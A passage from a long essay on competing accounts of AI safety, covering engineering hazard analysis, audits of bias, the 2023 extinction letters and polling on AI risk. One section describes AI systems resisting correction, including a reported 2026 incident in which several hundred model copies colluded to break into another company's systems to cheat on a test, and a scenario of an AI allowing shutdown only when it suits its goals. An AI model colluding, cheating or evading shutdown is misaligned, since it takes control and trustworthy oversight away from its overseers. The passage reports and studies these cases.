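**Safe exploration** is the problem of preventing a system from doing damage while it learns. In two fatal car crashes, a human could intervene, but this did not work as a safeguard. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review how operators behaved on their drives, but rarely did. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida and its driver died. He could have braked at any time, but investigators found that the car, which checked his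 attention through his hands on the steering wheel, did not keep him engaged.

Raji and Dobbe's example of **negative side effects** is a contest in which Netflix released customers' film ratings to improve its recommendations. A customer sued over the threat to privacy. Netflix stood to gain from the release, whereas no one benefits when the cleaning robot breaks a vase. A designer who wants to avoid side effects may have no control over a company that is willing to accept them.

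The third case concerned **scalable oversight**, the problem of supervising a system when good feedback is hard to get. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million on IBM's Watson, which was supposed to recommend treatments. Privacy law kept it from using patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug was approved based on 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The centre shut the project down before doctors used it to treat patients. IBM had more success with genetic data, which is consistent and well structured, so Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks are poorly suited to machine learning.

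Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study how people build and run AI systems, test their theories against real accidents, and give those affected a say in what counts as safe. Their cases show that the 2016 list misses important causes of accidents, but not how often those causes occur, because they picked the cases to illustrate the problems.

They also overstate one finding, reporting that the US National Transportation Safety Board declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause of the Arizona crash. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and traced the contributing factors to the company's safety culture. Leveson would not think this matters much, because she considers the line between main and contributing causes arbitrary. But the same reasoning applies to technical causes, since software that recognised the pedestrian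 might have saved her despite the distracted operator and the negligent managers.

### Khlaaf's analysis of Codex

Some engineers tried these methods inside OpenAI. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) analysed Codex, the company's model for writing computer code. Engineers normally know roughly what a machine can do before they ask how it might cause harm. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested it first. They found, for example, that it did well with two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more.

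They then gave each hazard a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and looked up the combination in a table of decisions. Their sample entries included these:

| Hazard | Rating | Decision | Rating after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build a weapons system | 1E | Acceptable with management review | 3E |
| Codex writes code biased against some groups | 2B | Unacceptable: stop and fix immediately | 2C |
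| Codex copies and extends a programmer's bugs | 2B | Unacceptable: stop and fix immediately | 2C |

A rating of 2C is still "undesirable", and senior managers must decide whether to accept it.

The team treated alignment as one source of hazards, alongside the law, the product's design, and its economic and environmental effects. They also added discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy to the usual list of losses. An engineering analysis can therefore cover much of what researchers on social harm care about, if someone includes those harms in the list of losses.

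Extinction fits the scheme badly. Severity 1, the highest category, begins with a single death, so a hazard that might kill one person gets the same rating as one that might kill everyone. If both are improbable, both are acceptable with a manager's approval. Bostrom's calculation tends the other way, because it multiplies even a tiny probability of extinction by 10¹⁶ future lives. An engineer could add a more severe category, but would still have to decide how unlikely extinction must be before a company may proceed, and there are no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood.

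The low rating for weapons also depended on Codex being able to write only short, tightly specified programs. Models passed that limit long ago. Khlaaf and colleagues had anticipated this and called for continuous testing. Aircraft software needs much less of it because its makers freeze the software once regulators have certified it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that when a company builds its product on another firm's model, the model may change without the company's consent, so the company's earlier evidence of safety no longer applies.

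### *Gender Shades*

Researchers on social harm often began instead by asking who suffers from a system's errors. In the best-known example, *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so they assembled a new one of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries.

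A year later Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published *Actionable Auditing*, which repeated the test on the companies' updated programs. The last column of the table gives their result for the group that had fared worst.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
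| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Microsoft's program was wrong about only 6 per cent of faces overall, but it was wrong about one in five darker-skinned women.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22 per cent. This is good evidence that public criticism caused much of the improvement, because general technical progress should have helped Amazon too. Part of the improvement could still have come from tuning the programs to the same set of photographs.

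Police searches require identifying a person, which is a different task from guessing their sex. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-matching algorithms. Many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though some of the most accurate showed little difference. IBM left the general facial recognition business in 2020, and Microsoft withdrew its sex-guessing feature in 2022.

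The gap narrowed, at least for the companies the audit had named, but some researchers had come to doubt that accuracy was the right aim. Raji and Dobbe point out that building and testing an accurate system takes millions of face images, often collected without consent. An accurate system is also more useful for surveillance. An engineer might call this a reliable component in a hazardous system, while a researcher of social harm might ask whether anyone should build it.

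### *Stochastic Parrots*

Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two others asked the same question about language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper appeared in 2021, after a dispute with Google over its publication. Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, says the company fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

Bender, Gebru and their colleagues made three main criticisms of ever larger models:

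- *Cost.* Training consumes a lot of energy. People in the Maldives may lose their homes to rising seas, but few companies were building language models for Dhivehi, which they speak.
- *Data.* A huge collection of internet text is not a fair sample of humanity. One popular collection came from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and about two thirds of American Reddit users were men. Filtering can make this worse, because deleting every page with a word from a list of obscenities also removes discussions among gay and transgender people. Once a collection is too big to document, nobody can check what it contains.
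- *Fluency.* A language model predicts which words are likely to follow others. The paper calls it a "stochastic parrot" because, on this view, it combines words without reference to their meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust the text too much. The paper recalls a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The translation was fluent, so nothing in it suggested a mistake.

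They recommended that developers weigh these costs before starting, collect only as much data as they can document, and consult the people a model may affect.

Philosophers still argue about whether language models grasp meaning, but the models' programming and mathematics now show that it was wrong to conclude from the phrase "stochastic parrot" that they would remain poor at reasoning. The criticisms about cost and data never depended on that conclusion. The point about fluency has become more important now that people treat chatbots as friends, and a more capable model may well be easier to trust too much.

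### Whose values?

The complaint about Reddit also applies to value alignment, because a machine that learns values from people has to learn them from particular people. In his 2020 paper, Gabriel considers machines that imitate a moral expert, learn from the recorded behaviour of millions of people, or win a contest between many simulated agents. Each method requires someone to make a moral choice first, such as which expert to imitate, whether to include the records of sociopaths and fanatics, or which agent behaved best. More data cannot settle these choices, because how people behave does not show how they should behave.

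Gabriel separates the minimal aim of keeping AI within some plausible set of human values and avoiding disaster from the maximal aim of matching the best values for a whole society or the world. Much of the extinction debate concerns the minimal aim, on which people agree easily because most of them don't want AI to wipe out humanity. They agree much less about the values that should govern hiring, policing or welfare.

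He therefore thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, rather than to discover the true morality and program it in. He discusses three approaches. The first looks for values that different traditions already share, with human rights as the leading candidate. The second, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. The third combines people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

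All three have difficulties. Shared values may be too vague to decide a hard case, philosophers disagree about what people would choose if they didn't know their position in society, and a majority can vote to mistreat a minority. Gabriel's approach also assumes that whoever controls the AI will adopt fair principles. Researchers on social harm doubt this, and they put more effort into laws and public pressure that could make companies adopt such principles.

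### A companion chatbot and its young users

The differences between the three accounts are easier to see in a single case. Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, friends or romantic partners. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She said he had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots, and that the company had released a dangerous product to children without proper safeguards. Families in other states also sued. In late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several of the cases, so those cases will produce no verdict on whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

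A researcher who holds the **catastrophe account** would begin with what the model's training rewarded. If the training favoured replies that kept people talking, the chatbot may have done what the company wanted. On Gabriel's list, it might also have matched a lonely teenager's revealed preferences, though not his interests. The researcher would run controlled tests to see whether the model encourages dependence or manipulates users, then retrain it and test again. Many people who hold this account would give the case low priority because a companion chatbot can't end humanity. Others would value it as an early, observable example of a system that gains influence over people by pleasing them.

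An **engineer** would list a user's death as a loss. The hazard would be that a user at risk of suicide is talking to the chatbot and no person knows. The constraint would be that the service must detect such users and bring in human help. The engineer would then use STPA's four questions to find ways this could go wrong. The service might never show a crisis message, show it to people who don't need it until they learn to ignore it, show it an hour late, or show it once and then resume the romantic conversation. The engineer would look for evidence in chat logs, complaints and simulated conversations.

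Khlaaf and colleagues had listed almost this hazard in July 2022, shortly before Character.AI opened to the public. Their examples of direct harm included encouraging suicide in a therapy setting and feeding addictive behaviour. They rate direct harm as severity 1, which means that even if it is only "occasional", operations must stop and the problem must be fixed immediately.

A researcher on social harm would ask who profited from the children's attachment to the product and who was free to leave. Lonely children make devoted customers, and the company collects intimate data from what they confide. Useful evidence would include the families' testimony, internal documents on design decisions, and data on which young people use such products most. The remedies would be legal liability, limits on the sale of intimate data, and rules against designs that exploit loneliness.

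| | Catastrophe account | Engineering account | Social-harm account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit studied | The model and its training | The whole service, including staff, parents and users | The company, its business and the people it affects |
| Cause of harm | An objective that conflicts with users' interests | Missing constraints or feedback | Profit from people with little power |
| Evidence | Controlled tests of the model | Hazard analysis, chat logs, incident reports | Testimony, internal documents, data on who is harmed |
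| Remedy | Retrain the model, or withhold it if it fails tests | Age checks, time limits, human help, or withdrawal | Liability, data protection, rules on design |
| Who decides | Mainly developers and outside evaluators | Engineers and managers, under regulators | Courts, lawmakers and affected families |

Most of these remedies could work together, but some conflict. The engineer's service has to monitor private conversations to notice a child in danger, and a researcher on social harm may regard that as surveillance of children by a company they have little reason to trust. Retraining is the quickest remedy and reaches every user at once, but it leaves the company to decide what is good for them.

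### Systems that work against correction

Alignment researchers have a serious objection to treating AI like aircraft or ferries, which is that an AI might try to deceive the people operating it. *AI safety mindset* compares the problem to computer security, where defenders face an intelligent opponent who searches for any weakness. A system smarter than its designers might get around a safeguard in ways they had never considered.

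The blogger Scott Alexander developed the objection in 2026, in *nicholas decker in hell*. Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, had predicted that people would make AI safe much as they made flying safe, by testing and fixing one problem after another. Alexander imagines Decker as the captive of slow-witted demons who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon behaves perfectly, and the demons conclude that they can safely make a million copies of him, each stronger than they are. But he obeyed only because he was weak, so they cannot tell from his record what the copies will do. Alexander also cites an incident in July 2026 in which several hundred copies of OpenAI models worked together to break into another company's systems in an attempt to cheat on a test.

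He admits in a footnote that the incident is weaker evidence than it looks, because cheating that a model learns in one kind of test doesn't immediately spread to other situations. Even so, if a system can tell when people are supervising it, its good behaviour under supervision is poor evidence of how it will behave unsupervised.

The objection is strongest against the approach Decker describes, of fixing problems as they appear. Leveson also rejects that approach, and wants engineers to identify hazards before anything goes wrong. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) extend her method, STPA, to AI that resists control. In one of their scenarios, an AI has goals its designers did not intend, and lets itself be switched off only when that serves those goals. They argue that STPA is suitable because it already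 covers systems made of people, who also deceive their supervisors. A chief executive, for example, controls thousands of employees who together know far more than he does.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because an AI might deceive faster and on a much larger scale than any employee. They call it an open question whether the method can deal with AGI or superintelligence. Their detailed analysis leaves out AI systems that conspire with one another, as the OpenAI models did in 2026.

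They also consider that no control structure might be able to contain a superintelligence. They say the analysis would still be useful then, because it would show designers that they should not build one. This is an ordinary conclusion in safety engineering. Leveson remarks that the surest way to prevent a nuclear bomb from going off by accident is not to build it, and Dobbe advises against general-purpose AI in many safety-critical settings. An engineer who accepted the alignment researchers' premises might therefore be stricter than many of them, since a good number work at companies trying to build such systems.

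People worried about extinction have also borrowed from the engineers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes much of the earlier writing on AI catastrophe as "inchoate hazard analysis" and recommends concepts from system safety to improve it. A hazard analysis can list "the model conceals its goals" as a scenario and specify that someone must be able to detect it, but it can't provide the means of detection. That requires working out how to infer a model's goals from its behaviour or internal workings, a problem that alignment researchers study and have not solved.

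## How extinction risk reached the public and governments, 2023 and 2024

Until 2023, most discussion of whether AI could end humanity took place among researchers, donors and readers of a few internet forums. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the subject had reached newspaper front pages, opinion polls and an international summit.

### The pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico conference eight years earlier, released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

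The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several non-profits, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Elon Musk signed early. Pranksters added a few fake signatures early on, after the letter leaked. The total eventually passed 31,000, but no leading company paused.

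The letter combined several meanings of safety. It asked whether we should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate every job, or replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The words "extinction" and "existential" appear only in titles in the footnotes. Many of the remedies would have suited a safety engineer, such as independent audits, certification, and protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the pause applied to any system above a certain power, whatever its use, while an engineer would first ask where people were going to use the system.

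Effective altruists paid for little of this. Fortune (2023) named the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, as co-founders of the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn has given the institute money and sits on its board. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described Musk's foundation as a major donor to the institute. The institute's *Finances* lists Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as its largest donor by far, because of an unconditional gift in 2021. *Future of Life Institute*, an article on the effective altruists' forum, puts Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute at $1.9 million, which would have covered about two weeks of its spending in 2025.

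Vitalik Buterin, the largest donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), did not set its policy either. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that he has since said his gift did not mean he agreed with the institute's political work, and that big campaigns on AI safety could end in authoritarian rule or a backlash.

### The reply from the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

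The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as evidence that AI posed profound risks. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

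They criticised the letter for leaving out three harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media was spreading prejudice and falsehood, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They blamed longtermism for this neglect. They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds", because it encourages people to trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and to answer for what their systems produce. They wanted the people affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

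The letter asked for watermarks and legal liability, and it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", so the claim that it addressed none of these harms is too strong. But it didn't mention data workers or artists, and it presented propaganda and job losses mainly as future choices. Longtermism also explains the letter's argument poorly, because the letter never appeals to the value of future generations.

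The institute published its own answers to critics the same day. It called discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers "deeply concerning", said that working on these harms was compatible with working on future ones, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", had told Reuters it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested measuring power by the computation used in training, a measure that governments soon adopted.

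The two groups disagreed more deeply about who should decide. The institute wanted AI companies and independent experts to write the safety protocols together. Gebru and colleagues did not think academics should decide either, because many academics depended on Silicon Valley's money.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-written *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. Effective altruist money was much more important to the centre than to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy had granted the centre more than $5 million in late 2022, and FTX had given it $6.5 million before the exchange collapsed.

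In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to make this easier and to show how many experts shared the concern. The statement therefore proposed no policy and did not explain how AI might cause extinction. It doesn't use the word "safety", but many readers learned from it to understand "AI safety" as preventing catastrophe, because the term was in the organisation's name.

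The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, among the signatories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. None of these three had signed the pause letter, which would have required their companies to stop some of their work. Meta's leaders signed neither document. Hendrycks wrote in the release that the world should also deal with AI's present harms.

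People who disagreed with each other could all sign a sentence this short. One signatory might have feared a machine that resists its makers, and another a terrorist using a chatbot. They might have put the probability of extinction at 50 per cent or at one in a thousand. The list of signatories was still informative. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky had taken the silence of experts as evidence against the fear, and nobody could do that now.

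### Bletchley and the two institutes

The British government was already interested. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office said they had discussed "existential threats". Sunak responded to the extinction statement by assuring people that the government was "looking very carefully at this", as quoted in YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023). In June he announced a summit.

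The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British government paid for it and limited its subject to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and especially to misuse and loss of control. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". MIRI had adopted the term "alignment" nine years earlier. The declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but did not mention extinction.

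More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained to Sunak that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, made a similar point in London on the first day of the summit. If an old man loses his health-care plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, is that not "existential" for him?

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute that week, and both have since dropped "safety" from the name. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million. Its first plan covered dangerous uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The American institute was part of the standards agency NIST and had about $10 million in its first year. Its tasks included developing standards for testing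 models and labelling AI-generated content, and it was to address known harms as well as emerging risks. Both institutes therefore had a broader remit than extinction risk, but the British one became better known for testing frontier models.

The governments at the summit also asked Bengio to lead a survey of the evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies with thresholds for severe risks. Those promises help explain why so many company policies now concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control.

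### Advisers, fellows and think tanks

Some of the people who advised these governments came from the field that effective altruists had built. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had called in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI", chaired the British taskforce. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. The technology site VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, had reported that some NIST staff opposed his appointment because of his ties to effective altruism.

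In Washington, much of the controversy concerned the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technical specialists and pays for them to work in government for a year or two. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. Horizon's critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers' attention towards remote catastrophes and towards licensing rules that suited the largest AI companies. Horizon replied that donors had no part in choosing or placing fellows, and that it did not tell fellows which policies to favour.

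Outside money had paid for congressional staff before. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress for fifty years, and Politico later reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies were helping fund its AI fellows. Even an honest fellow can affect policy, because an office with one AI specialist will tend to hear about the problems that specialist knows best.

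Open Philanthropy also supported research institutes. It gave $55 million to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. In 2023, it gave more than $15 million to RAND, an older and much larger think tank. Politico reported that RAND staff had helped with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. RAND replied that its funders do not influence its findings.

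The reporting rule fits the catastrophe account because it applies to the most powerful models regardless of their use. But the order also directed agencies to address discrimination in housing, benefits and criminal justice. The grants and jobs show that people worried about catastrophe had access to the officials who wrote the order, but not what it would have contained without that access, especially as the heads of the leading AI companies could ask for a meeting themselves.

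### What the news covered

Three studies of news coverage help to show how prominent extinction was, although each counted something different.

Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins sorted 671 headlines about AI published in British newspapers between January and May 2023. Warnings of impending danger were the most common theme, but not all of them were about extinction.

Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund examined 5,846 articles published on popular English-language news sites in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They used software that identifies each word's role in a sentence, then read samples themselves. Coverage of AI rose about tenfold. Articles also quoted or discussed experts and political leaders more, and linked AI with danger more often. The study period ended around the time of the extinction statement, so most of the change they measured came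 before it.

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos compared how often news organisations in 27 countries reported different harms of AI. Harms to society ranked first of six categories, followed by legal harms and violations of rights. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead only of environmental harms. This is evidence against the idea that extinction crowded other harms out of the news altogether, although the totals could hide a few weeks in 2023 when extinction received heavy coverage.

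### Concern among the public

The best evidence on American opinion comes from YouGov, which has asked people repeatedly since April 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned. The 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication that reported YouGov's result, and the others come from YouGov's reports of April 2023, November 2023, June 2025 and April 2026.

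| Date | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Most of these polls have a margin of error of three or four points, so the fall and recovery are probably real. But Americans were no more worried in spring 2026 than in the days after the pause letter, even though AI had become far more capable.

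YouGov changed the second poll to address criticism of the first, which had mentioned the letter and its "profound risks" before asking about extinction. This time YouGov first asked people how likely they thought AI was to end humanity and let them answer that it was impossible, but the result hardly changed. AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, but ahead of asteroids.

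Naming a cause seems to increase concern. Only 43 per cent of respondents were worried about the end of the human race in general, but 66 per cent were worried that nuclear weapons would end it. This is inconsistent, because nuclear weapons are one of the ways the human race could end. A quarter were also concerned about an alien invasion, so an answer of "somewhat concerned" may not indicate much worry.

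By autumn 2026 some polls were producing much larger numbers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, for a total of 63 per cent. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) describes all of them as afraid, although a person can see a moderate risk without fearing it.

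The wording of the question makes a large difference to poll results, as four polls from 2026 show. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) has the lowest figure, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest.

| Poll | Belief or feeling | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June | It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
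| YouGov, March–April | Concerned that AI "will cause" the end of the human race | 45% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival | 73% |

Being concerned that something could be a threat is a much weaker view than thinking extinction likely. Some of the difference may also reflect a real increase in concern over the summer, as news spread of AI agents breaking into outside systems. Separating the two explanations would require asking the same question before and after the summer.

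Few people make extinction a political priority. Only 6 per cent of the 3,008 registered voters in Jain's poll placed AI among their two most important issues. Nearly all of the voters who considered extinction likely left AI out of their top two.

More people worry about ordinary harms from AI than about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 63 per cent were very concerned about deepfakes, 54 per cent about privacy, 45 per cent about jobs and 18 per cent about the end of the human race. Among the fifteen harms other than extinction on YouGov's list, the reinforcement of social biases came last, with 37 per cent very concerned. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. When Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to do harm and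 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

Most people want AI development to slow down. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 48 per cent said that AI was good enough and that developers should pause, while 31 per cent wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a similar view in a poll for the Associated Press. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed progress. People could support such standards under any of the three accounts of AI safety.

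### Where the concern came from

When YouGov asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 5 per cent picked robots or AI in 2016 and 7 per cent in February 2022. By June 2023 the figure was 17 per cent, and no other cause had risen. Films are a poor explanation for the change, since Britons had been watching killer robots for decades. But films may have made the idea easy to imagine once people had another reason to take it seriously.

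The public letters are a more plausible cause, but ChatGPT appeared in the same interval and the British figures can't separate them. The American series began only after the pause letter, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. YouGov did run one useful experiment in April 2023. It divided people at random into three groups and asked each whether they supported a six-month pause:

- With no mention of the letter, 57 per cent were in favour.
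- After reading about the letter and its warning, 61 per cent were.
- After reading about the letter and its critics, 60 per cent were.

With about 330 people in each group, differences this small could easily be chance. One sentence about a letter did little to change people's views, though months of news coverage might do more. The later fall in concern is also hard to attribute to campaigners, who had more money and staff in 2024 than in 2023.

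Company leaders have warned of extinction too, and by September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk were all calling for slower development. About half of Americans thought such warnings sincere, while 26 per cent took them for marketing. Yet 74 per cent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may believe a warning from someone they distrust if it goes against that person's interests. Political leaders seem to have had limited influence on public opinion about the risk. President Trump dismissed the fears, but 60 per cent of his voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 per cent of Harris's. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap between the parties, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

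Surveys have found that regular users of AI are more worried than other people that it will end humanity, but also more hopeful about its effect on society. In April 2023, 63 per cent of those who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, against 37 per cent of those who never did. In YouGov's survey of March 2025, 56 per cent of weekly users expected AI to be good for society, compared with 19 per cent of everyone else. Using a capable chatbot may convince people that AI is powerful, which makes both large benefits and large dangers easier to believe in. Age could also explain part of the pattern, because young people tend to use AI more, and in 2023 adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to worry that it would end humanity.

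## The case against the extinction framing and the answers to it

The open letters of 2023 made extinction from AI a public topic, and critics sharpened objections that some of them had raised since 2021. They said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, descends from eugenics, serves AI companies, lacks evidence, and treats a political question as a technical one. Only the objection about evidence directly concerns whether AI could kill everyone. The others could be right even if the danger is real, because a true warning can still distract from present harms or serve AI companies.

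### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI was already doing damage. Timnit Gebru has made the same complaint, and so has David Thorstad, separately from his objections to Bostrom's calculation. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the fear is found mostly in wealthy countries, while places such as Kenya were dealing with online misinformation before chatbots arrived.

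Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument in roughly this form:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and turns legislators towards AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
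3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it have held steady or grown. They do accept that some choices involve a trade-off, since removing prejudice from a model's training data may do nothing to stop a model that resists control. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he is not neutral in this dispute.

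Attention to present harms may have grown, but their evidence also does not show whether it would have grown more if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, researchers need a comparison group that has not heard the warning.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the last read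 nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the main effects of reading about extinction. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

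| What participants rated | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
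| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

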